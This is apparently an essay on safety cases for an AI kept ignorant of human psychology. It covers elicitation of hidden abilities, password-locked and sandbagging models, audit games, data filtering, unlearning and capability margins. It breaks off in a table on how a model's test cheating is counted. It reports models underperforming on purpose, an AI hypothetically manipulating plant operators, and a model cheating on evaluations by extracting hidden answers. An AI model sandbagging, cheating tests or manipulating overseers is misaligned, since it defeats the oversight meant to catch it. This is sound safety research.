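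AISI's practice networks have little to do with psychology, and nobody seems to have measured the same effect for working out how people think. The effect probably occurs there too, because reconstruction can be a long task. If an AI has to compare thousands of past decisions to notice the night supervisor's habit, it will seem unable to do so when tested on a small budget.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

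More tokens won't help if the AI has an ability and doesn't use it. Further training might, but this is hard to study because nobody knows what an ordinary model can really do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained language models to give their best answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, mostly by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Because they had the password, they could check how much they had recovered.

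The results depended heavily on what the testers had to work with:

- *Good demonstrations.* On programming and maths problems, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. On a multiple-choice exam it took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution.
- *Mediocre demonstrations.* When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model overtook that model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples it got.
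- *Only a score.* Rewarding correct answers recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was so bad that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.
- *Demonstrations on other subjects.* Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others. Training on a subject that had never been locked helped much less.

Most of these models had learned to hide the ability only at the end of their training, which might have made the hiding easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained some very small models with the password from the start. Those models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

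Testers of the engineering AI would have good demonstrations for predicting operators' decisions, because records show what operators decided in the past. They would have no demonstrations for influencing operators. They could hire skilled human manipulators to provide some, but *When does capability elicitation bound risk* warns that a model may do worse by imitating people than by using strategies that suit it. This might be true of an AI that represents the night supervisor as a pattern in source 17. Testers could instead reward the AI for succeeding, but that would work only if it sometimes succeeded by accident, as it would with an operator who approves half of all designs.

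*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that locked models like these are easy to unlock, so a method that works on them may succeed because the lock is weak. The locked models also differ from a restricted system because they already had the ability stored. One example can unlock a stored ability, but these experiments don't show that it would lead an AI to derive, through many steps, something it has never worked out.

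### Models that do badly on purpose

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. DeepMind's tests of Gemini had no safeguard against it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, used a game to test whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to estimate how likely it was that each model was underperforming on each test.

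In the first phase, the testers spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly judged all three honest models to be underperforming. One of those three was a copy of a weak model that the testers already knew and trusted, and its makers had padded the copy to look larger. In the second phase, the testers could also fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

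Fine-tuning was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were holding back. Training on one correct demonstration of a test task restored both underperforming models to full performance on that task, although the testers ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. It also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less for a safety case, because the designers need to know what the AI can do, not why it did badly before.

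Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform for their own reasons. They studied only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of testers, so their results don't establish a general detection rate.

To sandbag, or deliberately fail, a test of its knowledge of people, a restricted AI would have to expect that a low score would change what its testers do, and that expectation is itself a model of human behavior. An AI that is truly ignorant of people therefore couldn't sandbag in this way. The designers can't use this as a premise, though, because they are trying to prove that the AI is ignorant of people. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* suggests checking for a common warning sign, which is that a model is strangely bad at something compared with its other abilities.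 That check is useless here because the engineering AI is supposed to be strangely bad at understanding people.

### Tests that teach

One of the tasks in the sandbagging game was tic-tac-toe against a program that always played the same way. After training on a single winning game, most of the models won nearly every time, because they could repeat the moves they had seen. On another task, training on one demonstration raised an underperforming model's score by about 35 points, while giving it the password raised the score by only 13. In both cases, the training probably added ability as well as revealing it.

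A test can teach a system some of what it is meant to measure, and this is a particular problem for tests of knowledge about humans. Such leakage matters little when testing an ordinary model's knowledge of chemistry, because the model has already been trained on plenty of it. But the safety of the engineering AI depends on its ignorance of people, and a test of that ignorance has to contain something about people. Even the question "Which of these designs will operator 12 reject?" reveals that operators differ from each other. If the testers also give the answers, they teach the AI about how those operators make decisions.

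The course could be very short. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that one example can settle which of many possible rules applies. Suppose the AI has derived 1,000 rules an operator might follow, and 999 of them predict approval for a certain design. A rejection leaves only one rule and gives the AI about 10 bits from a yes-or-no answer. Such answers are rare, so the average is still below one bit, but good testers look for questions that separate one rule from another.

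As a precaution, testers can examine a copy of the AI and then delete it, so the AI that goes to the plant never sees the test. They can also give each question to a fresh copy, so that no copy learns from an earlier question.

This protects the deployed AI if the testers isolate the copies. The copies trained most on people are more dangerous than the original, so the testers have to keep them isolated and confirm that they are deleted. They also have to keep the copies' transcripts out of the next version's training data. Developers who use test results to choose between candidate AIs also pass a little information to the chosen AI, as with the 1,000 candidate networks earlier.

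Disposable copies don't make the score easier to interpret. Suppose a copy reaches 70% after 200 practice questions. It may already have known how to predict operators and only needed to see what the testers wanted, or it may have learned how from the questions. Without practice, the copy can't learn from the questions, but it may fail because it doesn't understand the task, even if it can predict operators.

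Testers can also practise with one set of tasks and test the AI on another. This makes it harder for the AI to pass by memorising alone. But if the two sets differ too much, the practice may not draw out the ability that the test needs. The essay on elicitation adds that a model might then underperform only on the test.

### Telling teaching from eliciting

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes elicitation as making behaviour that a model can already reach more likely, and creation as extending what the model can reach. Testers can't tell which is happening from the training method, because demonstrations and rewards can each do either. Donoway and colleagues suggest looking at how much a model has to absorb from the examples to improve.

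They measure this with a quantity called *excess description length*. The tester shows the model a series of questions. Before revealing each answer, the tester records the model's error, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, and then trains the model on that answer. At the end, the tester measures the model's average error on new questions. For n training examples,

information absorbed = (sum of the n errors during training) − n × (average error after training)

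If the answers are random, the errors don't fall and the result is close to zero. If the model improves, the result is the number of bits of useful, general information it took from the examples.

Donoway and colleagues expect that a model that already has an ability will absorb a little information quickly, with each further example adding less. A model that has to learn the ability should absorb much more, and the amount per example may rise at first as the model puts the parts of the ability together. *Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, reports these patterns across several families of language models and tasks ranging from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, and sometimes one example was enough. The most convincing evidence they describe comes from an intervention. Teaching models a skill such as multiplication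 in advance cut the information they later needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

Another approach limits how much new information training can store in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. If training so few parameters made the engineering AI good at predicting people in many different situations, most of the knowledge was probably there already. The test wouldn't show much about a simple habit, such as an operator's preferred report style, because that takes only one bit and the training itself could have added it.

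The designers also need to compare the AI with a *matched control model*, which is a model of the same size and training effort whose exposure to human material is known. Suppose the control learned from computer-generated puzzles that contain no human material. Testers give both models a belief-attribution test in terms they can handle. An operator approves a drawing, someone changes it, and the operator hasn't opened the new version. The models must predict which version the operator's next order will match. Guessing between the two versions gets 50%. The scores below are invented.

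| Training examples | Restricted system | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 59% | 50% |
| 200 | 70% | 53% |
| 2,000 | 79% | 70% |

A test without training would have found no difference between the restricted system and the control, but the restricted system reaches 70% accuracy after 200 training examples and the control needs 2,000. A model that assigns 70% probability to its answers and is right 70% of the time has an average error of 0.88 bits. If each model's error averaged 0.95 bits before it reached that level, the restricted system learned about 14 bits from its examples and the control about 137. The restricted system seems to have started with something useful for attributing beliefs, which would undermine a safety case based on the claim that it had no knowledge of people.

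Other explanations are possible, and testers could check most of them:

- *Answer format.* The restricted system may have seen two-choice questions before. Testers could first train both models on the format, using questions about materials.
- *General learning ability.* Engineering data may simply produce a better learner than puzzles do. If the restricted system is also ten times faster at learning an unfamiliar board game, its advantage has little to do with people.
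- *A related skill.* An AI that has studied control systems knows that a valve may respond to an out-of-date sensor reading. The operator with an old drawing poses much the same problem. Testers could compare the models on a version with sensors in place of operators.
- *Training settings.* A learning rate that suits one model may hold back the other. Donoway and colleagues stress that their measure depends on the training algorithm, so testers should try several settings.
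- *Chance.* One run of each model isn't enough. Testers would need to repeat the comparison with different networks and examples.

The explanation from control systems is less innocent than it sounds. An AI that can treat an operator as a valve with an old reading has a head start in predicting operators, whether or not it ever thought about people before the test. For the inability claim, it matters more that the AI reached 70% in 200 examples than where the head start came from. At 20 decisions a day, the plant could supply 200 examples in ten working days. (The comparison is rough, since daily work won't come as neatly labelled as a training set.)

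If both models had needed 2,000 examples, the designers would have some evidence that the restricted system had no head start on this test, though it could still have one on a different test. A well-matched control is also hard to find, because engineering data contain traces of people throughout. A control without those traces has to learn from something other than real engineering data, so the two models would differ in more than their exposure to humans. Several controls trained on different known amounts of human material would help, as they would for probes.

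### Can better elicitation close the gap?

Someone who trusts testing could reply that these problems mostly affect weak tests, and that a tester who uses good demonstrations, ample computation and fine-tuning will usually find the capabilities a system has. The experiments strongly support this reply, since a single demonstration recovered so much of what researchers had hidden. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* also argues that training shouldn't need many examples to make a model stop holding back, because this is a simple change, like getting a model to stop refusing requests, which takes few examples.

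The same essay lists three conditions for this to work. The model must underperform in training in the same way as in the test, the training must penalise the underperformance, and the penalty must remove it. The last condition can fail even if the model is not trying to hide anything, because some abilities may never have come from training directly. For example, a model that learns from experience over a month of use may have picked up that skill by generalising from shorter periods, and developers may have no practical way to train it over a full month. This ability worries the engineering AI's designers most, because operators' habits become visible only over many decisions.

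Designers could test their testers by hiding a known ability in a copy of the AI and asking a separate team to recover it. Success would be encouraging, but the designers can hide only abilities they already know how to produce. They couldn't use this exercise to check whether the team would find a way of predicting people that nobody has ever drawn out of the AI.

A lower bound is still useful. A single success can refute a claim of inability, so even low-effort tests can serve as a first screen. Failures become more informative as more effort goes into the tests, especially if the score has stopped rising. An AI that stays at 50% with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens is more reassuring than one that climbs from 50% to 52% to 57%, even if both are below the threshold.

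A failed test is most useful when the testers give the AI far more help than it will get in use. The safety case for the engineering AI covers six months, or about 130 working days, in which an operator would make 2,600 decisions. Suppose testers train copies on 26,000 decisions by similar operators, with every answer labelled, several training methods and a lot of computing power, and the copies still can't beat guessing. The AI at the plant would have to do better with a tenth of the data and no labelled answers. It might do so if it learned in a way that the tests couldn't reproduce, but the designers would have much stronger grounds for doubt than a single failed test could give them.

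## What happens when a model is trained with a subject left out?

No one seems to have published a test of a capable model trained without material about people. In the closest experiments, researchers left out another subject, such as medicine or the biology of dangerous pathogens, and tested what the model knew afterwards. The results suggest that developers can keep much of a narrow subject out of a model. But the model can use the missing facts once someone puts them in its input, and human psychology is much harder to leave out than a branch of biology.

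Ordinary models are trained on an enormous amount of text about people, so their test scores don't show how a model trained without it would perform. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts how early models passed theory-of-mind tests meant for children, which led to a claim that the ability had emerged without anyone training for it. Critics replied that the training data contained the test questions and their answers. The chess networks that learned to estimate players' skill are a closer case, but they were small and were trained entirely on human decisions.

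### Leaving out part of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough filtering experiment. They were worried about models that anyone can download and retrain, because users can easily strip out safeguards that developers add after training. So they tried to keep such a model from learning, from the start, a body of fairly harmless biology that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

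The full filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues kept 6,178 terms that were concentrated in those papers and less common in general biology.
2. Software searched every training document for the terms. About 8% of the documents contained at least two of them.
3. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read those documents and decided which ones to remove.

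The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged. The "weak" filter used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens of training text. In a test on labelled documents, the search flagged 98% of those on the subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the version of the filter that needed the most computation used less than 1% as much as training did.

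O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of the subject, where guessing scores 25%. To limit such shortcuts, one of their tests used only questions that three other models couldn't reliably answer from the choices alone. In another, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

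| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject, choices visible | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Filtered subject, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities. How well it appeared to remove the subject depended on the test. When the models rated each answer separately, those trained with the strong filter did no better than guessing. When they could see the choices, the filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Part of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this skill also explains why one kind of attack raised scores only when the choices were visible. Designers who reported only one of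 the two tests could give a very misleading picture of how well the filter worked.

### How long does the ignorance last?

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant papers, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier safeguards.

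Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the missing subject. But it quickly undid the effects of *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a subject.

For the engineering AI's plant, 305 million tokens is a lot of text. The 1,000 operator queries in the earlier budget come to about 200,000 words, roughly a thousandth as much. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The dataset and test they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, whereas the engineering AI's operators would produce material about themselves for free.

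*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the resistance result. It argues that a model can hold no information about the removed data and still relearn quickly, and that the filtered models' apparent advantage can disappear without any change in what the models initially know. If this is right, slow relearning is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Designers also couldn't infer slow relearning from ignorance, so even with a data-processing bound of zero bits, they wouldn't know how quickly the AI could learn about people once it had the chance.

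### Putting the missing facts back in the input

The filtered models had much less trouble when they were given the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of scientific papers, which were hard for a non-expert to answer without the summary and trivial with it. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the summaries.

Circuit breaking did make the models worse at using the summaries, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. But none of the combinations they tried held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the summaries.

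This is a serious problem for the claim that the engineering AI can't learn about people while in use. If an operator attaches a handover note such as "keep it short, nights never reads past page one", the AI can learn about the supervisor just by understanding the note, even if it has stored nothing about supervisors. Filtering leaves that kind of understanding in place, because the models need it for everything else.

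The result may be less of a problem for an AI that has never learned English. O'Brien and colleagues' models had read hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text and lacked only one subject, so they could already understand most of a summary and use it to fill in what was missing. An AI trained on load calculations might learn nothing from the handover note. But it could still learn from a list of reports, their lengths and the decisions on them, because those are numbers.

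O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false material about the subject, expecting it to make the models more ignorant. It did not clearly do so, and fine-tuning on it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false material made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the tests. Designers who give a restricted system a few crude or fictional people, so that it can handle requests politely, risk a similar effect.

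### Results from AI companies and larger models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would get 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the advantage over guessing, and it caused no significant loss on standard tests of useful abilities.

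OpenAI also filtered its open-weight model's training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to a model card quoted by Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies say very little about how they train their models. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed companies' public statements and found that none of those companies had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

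There doesn't seem to be a published replication of *Deep Ignorance* on much larger models. The best evidence about scale comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, for which Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They tested removing whole documents and also individual tokens, which let them cut a sentence about a drug and keep the rest of the page.

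Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens from the training data worked better than removing whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with tokens removed. With whole documents removed, it needed about one thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

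Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, measured by the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. The filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A safety case has to keep the AI's knowledge of people below some fixed threshold, so the designers would care more about that slow improvement than about the gap.

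Rathi and Radford also recall an accident that shows how a subject can get through a document filter. GPT-2's developers trained it on web pages classed as English, but some of the pages contained a few words of French, such as a quoted joke. That was enough for people to get basic French out of the model. Engineering documents similarly contain small amounts of information about people, such as a comment beside a drawing or an apology for a late delivery.

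Some of the researchers who know filtering best don't think it is enough. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution, and predicted that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". *DETER* (2026) starts from filtering and examines whether developers could use the excluded material to make a model harder to train on that subject later. For the engineering AI, this would mean using material about people in its training to keep it ignorant of them, so its designers could no longer make even the data claim.

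### Is it better to leave a subject out or take it out later?

Filtering requires developers to train a new model. It would be cheaper to take an ordinary model and try to remove what it has learned about people, which researchers call *unlearning*. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them.

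One strict definition of unlearning requires zero mutual information between the removed answer and the model's final weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the developers had trained the model and then made it unlearn the date in the same way, the final weights should not be predictably different.

Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger used a practical test:

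1. Choose a set of facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of different events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining the model on the first group of facts can't teach it the second group, because the two are unrelated. If the retrained model gets the second group right, those facts must already have been in its weights.

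Deeb and Roger gave each unlearned model and the original model the same retraining, then compared their accuracy. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, so most of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

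Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. The questions had four choices, so even complete removal would leave a rate of at least 25%, and a rate under 35% means that little survived. They conclude that unlearning can look much more effective than it is if researchers test it only on facts they have recently taught the model.

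Rathi and Radford later reported similar evidence: their filtered models were ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than models treated with a leading unlearning method. Designers who had made an ordinary model unlearn psychology would therefore have a weak case that it was ignorant of the subject. The engineering AI's designers have a stronger case because they left the material out from the start.

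Deeb and Roger's test would be hard to use on the engineering AI because it depends on facts that are independent of each other, and facts about people rarely are. If an AI learns that four operators skim long reports, it can reasonably guess that a fifth does too, even if it knew nothing about any of them before. Deeb and Roger say their method can't test whether a model has unlearned a general capability such as coding, for much the same reason. Theory of mind is more like coding than like a list of birthdays, so it would be better to compare the AI's learning curve with that of a matched control model.

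### Piecing together a fact from scattered hints

In the experiments described so far, the model received the missing facts either in later training or in its input. The closest experiment to reconstruction is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model could infer a fact that its training data never stated.

In one task, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". A typical example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added some noise to the distances. No single example was enough to identify the city as Paris, but all of them together were.

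Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model which city it was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out any reasoning. Across five hidden cities, it named the right one 56% of the time. It also answered questions about the local food correctly at a rate well above the baseline, so it had linked the label to information it had already learned about the city.

A task with coins is closer to what the engineering AI would face. The models saw the results of individual flips and had to learn how often each coin landed heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Treutlein and colleagues could tell from the trained models' probabilities which coin a model had learned in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. The engineering AI's designers worry about the same pattern, with operators in place of coins and approvals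 in place of heads. However, the models' absolute accuracy was low, and they had thousands of neatly labelled examples.

The models that Treutlein and colleagues tested did worse on complicated tasks. In one, each training example came from one of two arithmetic functions, and the data didn't include the functions' names or how many there were. GPT-3.5 identified the pair somewhat better than chance but still did poorly. It also struggled to describe some of the more complex functions it had learned to compute. Treutlein and colleagues thought models at the time probably couldn't do this kind of inference in situations that matter for safety, because those would be much more complex.

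That judgement is now over two years old. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where both were tested, and current models are far stronger than either. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on current models. They might do much better, especially if allowed to reason at length, so the 2024 failures shouldn't reassure anyone.

The successes in *Connecting the Dots* don't transfer directly either. GPT-3.5's training data already covered where Paris is and what people eat there, so the model only had to work out which familiar city fitted the distances. A restricted system has learned no personalities to match an operator against. To reconstruct general psychology, it would have to form the concept of a person as well as work out the facts about one. It wouldn't need that concept to learn one operator's habits, so the paper's results are more worrying for the branch of the safety case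 about particular operators than for the one about people in general.

### Models that have never read about the present

Another way to leave something out is to train a model only on text from before a certain year. Such a model could be a good test of reconstruction, since researchers could give it what people knew in 1913 and see whether it works out something people discovered in 1920.

Several models of this kind now exist, but their developers have mostly had to establish first whether the model really is ignorant of what came later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its model and similar ones on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how surprising a description of each event and its date was to each model. Surprise rose around each model's cut-off year, as it should, but the paper cautions that this measure can't rule out leaks from later text.

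*Lüshi-1840* (2026) had similar trouble with a model trained on classical Chinese text from before 1840. A model that only continues text can't report its own cut-off, and asking it questions partly tests whether it can follow instructions. So the paper measured the model's prediction error on year-by-year histories of events before and after 1840. The error rose for later years, but it also rose for models trained on older text without a cut-off at 1840, so the rise alone doesn't show that the cut-off worked.

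The list of word pieces that a model reads can also leak information about the omitted subject. A program called a tokenizer builds this list from a large body of text, and a common word often gets its own piece. If the list came from recent text, a single piece for "COVID" would reveal to a model trained on older text that the word later became common. *SciTBERT* (2026) trained a separate model for every year from 2013 to 2025, and gave each year its own tokenizer to avoid this problem. The engineering AI's designers would likewise have to build its tokenizer from engineering text, because a general-purpose one might have single pieces for "sorry" and "afraid", which would leak a little information about humans before training started.

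Tests of rediscovery are harder to find, and none seems to have settled whether these models can work out later knowledge. The results would also be hard to interpret, because if the 1913 model correctly answered a question about 1920, it might have worked out the answer or learned it from a misdated page. Either explanation would weaken the engineering AI's safety case, but the designers would need to know which was true. They could fix a leak by improving the filter, but that would not stop an AI that can work out the missing knowledge.

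### How far does this carry over to psychology?

*Deep Ignorance* succeeded in large part because its subject has its own vocabulary. A term was listed only if it was concentrated in papers on that subject. Words such as "want", "believe" and "tired" would fail that test because people use them everywhere. Text can also reveal a great deal about people without using any such words, as the alarm standard and the record of rejected designs do. Filtering information about people out of general text would therefore be much harder.

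It counts less against the engineering AI, because its designers can start with nothing and add load calculations and circuit layouts one source at a time, rather than removing material about people from the whole web. The smaller and more artificial the sources are, the less the AI can learn about people from them, though the AI would probably also be less useful.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies that don't need such knowledge, such as toxic language. This is speculation, but it fits the results they reviewed. Human psychology would include both. A filter might remove a particular finding about how people respond to deadlines, because it comes from a few documents, but a model could get a rough sense that readers prefer good news to bad from almost any written exchange. Discussing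 a related method called GRAM, Anthropic similarly says that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

The missing facts also differ in how easily an AI could derive them. Laboratory biology contains many details that nobody could guess without doing the experiment, so a model that never read them is likely to stay ignorant. An AI could infer some useful facts about people from general principles, such as that an overworked inspector skips items. Using psychology to cause harm may also take less knowledge than building a biological weapon, since an operator's preference between two report styles is a single bit. Both differences make the filtering results look more reassuring about psychology than they should.

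The designers' strongest argument is that a restricted system would lack much else besides psychology. O'Brien and colleagues' models knew English, general biology and a good deal about the world, and Rathi and Radford deliberately kept biology while removing medicine. Those models could connect a missing fact to things they already understood. The engineering AI would have to build much more of the surrounding knowledge itself, and no experiment here shows a model doing that.

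No experiment here shows that a capable model can't reconstruct a subject left out of its training. The filtering studies used fairly small models, mostly tested what they had stored, and didn't let them reason for long, so they provide little evidence about what an AI could derive. Researchers could study this without building a restricted system, by training a much stronger model on biology without medicine and giving it plenty of time to work out the medical facts it had never read. If it recovered many of them, that would seriously weaken the argument from missing data, even for a subject that is easy to filter.

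## How much margin is needed as capability grows?

Even if tests suggest that the engineering AI knows very little about people, its designers still have to decide how little is little enough. The *threshold* is the level of knowledge or skill about humans at which the harm becomes possible, and the *margin* is the gap that a safety argument requires between measured ability and that threshold. An AI measured at half the threshold isn't safe if its true ability is three times its measured ability, or will be by the next test.

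### Adding up the margin

The margin has to cover the elicitation gap, any improvement in the AI before the next test, and errors in the measurement itself. If each of these multiplies ability by some factor, they add up on a logarithmic scale, and the safety argument needs

log(measured ability) + log(elicitation gap) + log(growth before the next test) + log(measurement error) < log(threshold)

The elicitation gap here is the AI's real ability divided by the highest ability testers elicited. If ability doubles every d months and the next test is t months away, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) by then.

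Suppose ability doubles every four months and the designers test every six. By the next test, the AI will be about 2.8 times as able (2^(6/4)). Suppose also that better elicitation could quadruple the measured ability, and the measurement could be too low by a factor of two. Multiplying the three factors gives about 23, so measured ability must be below about 1/23 of the threshold. If ability doubles every 89 days instead, the growth factor is about 4.1, and measured ability must be below about 1/33 of the threshold.

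These inputs are only illustrations. The doubling times come from software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on these tasks by *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

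A twofold measurement error is about right for at least one model. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, or a factor of 2.2 either way. The fourfold elicitation gap is a guess.

The table keeps that gap and the twofold error, and changes only the growth.

| Doubling time | Time until the next test | Growth | Measured ability must be below |
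|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 1.7 | 1/13 of the threshold |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 | 1/23 |
| 89 days | 6 months | 4.1 | 1/33 |
| 4 months | 9 months | 4.8 | 1/38 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 | 1/64 |

A test that comes three months late therefore raises the required margin from 23 to 38. Designers who rely on outside testers should allow for such delays. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay a measurement or make METR skip a release.

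The growth factor applies in full only if the safety case also covers new versions of the AI, because trend lines compare new models with older ones. An engineering AI with fixed weights could still improve if it got better tools or more computing time, or if it learned from its operators' decisions, but perhaps much more slowly than the trend.

A bigger difficulty is that there is no agreed scale for how well an AI can reconstruct human psychology, so "1/23 of the threshold" has no settled meaning. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even ordinary AI capability has no such scale. To say how much better one model is than another, you need units that are the same size all along the scale, as degrees Celsius are, and benchmark scores don't have such units.

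Time horizons are at least measured in hours, but they have the same problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 23-fold margin would be much weaker if half of it fell between 2 and 30 minutes.

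The engineering AI's designers could make their own rough scale by counting how many decisions the AI has to see before it can predict an operator. Suppose the AI becomes dangerous if it can learn an operator's habits from six months of decisions, or 2,600 in total. A 23-fold margin would mean copies of the AI still can't beat guessing after seeing about 59,000 decisions. The 26,000-decision test suggested earlier provides only a tenfold margin.

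But that test also gives labelled answers and extra training to the copies, so it already covers some of the elicitation gap. If it covers all of the gap, the designers need a margin of only 5.7, or about 15,000 decisions, and the test is long enough. They would have to argue that it does cover the whole gap, and they would still be guessing how fast ability grows on this scale.

### How many failed attempts are enough?

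Testers may also see no successes because they ran too few trials. This *sampling error* is best treated separately, because more trials reduce it but don't help with anything else in the formula.

Take the pass mark that Dassanayake and colleagues suggested, which is 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 1% when

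n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

So testers need about 4,603 trials with no successes. If they see one success, they need about 6,600 trials in all. An operator who makes 20 decisions a day would take 230 working days to provide 4,603 trials, which is longer than the safety case is meant to last.

The pass mark may also be too lenient for the plant. If the AI tried to manipulate the operator on all 2,600 decisions and succeeded 0.1% of the time, it would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a success rate below about 1 in 260,000. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 1.2 million trials without a success.

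These figures are valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose testers run 4,603 trials but use only 50 scenarios, and the AI always does the same thing in a given scenario. They effectively have 50 trials, which support only the claim that the AI succeeds in fewer than about 9% of scenarios. The results also don't cover methods that the testers didn't try, however many trials they run.

### Does ability grow smoothly?

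The formula assumes that testers can estimate roughly how capable an AI is today and how fast it will improve. Both became harder to estimate in 2026.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how testers count such attempts:

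| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
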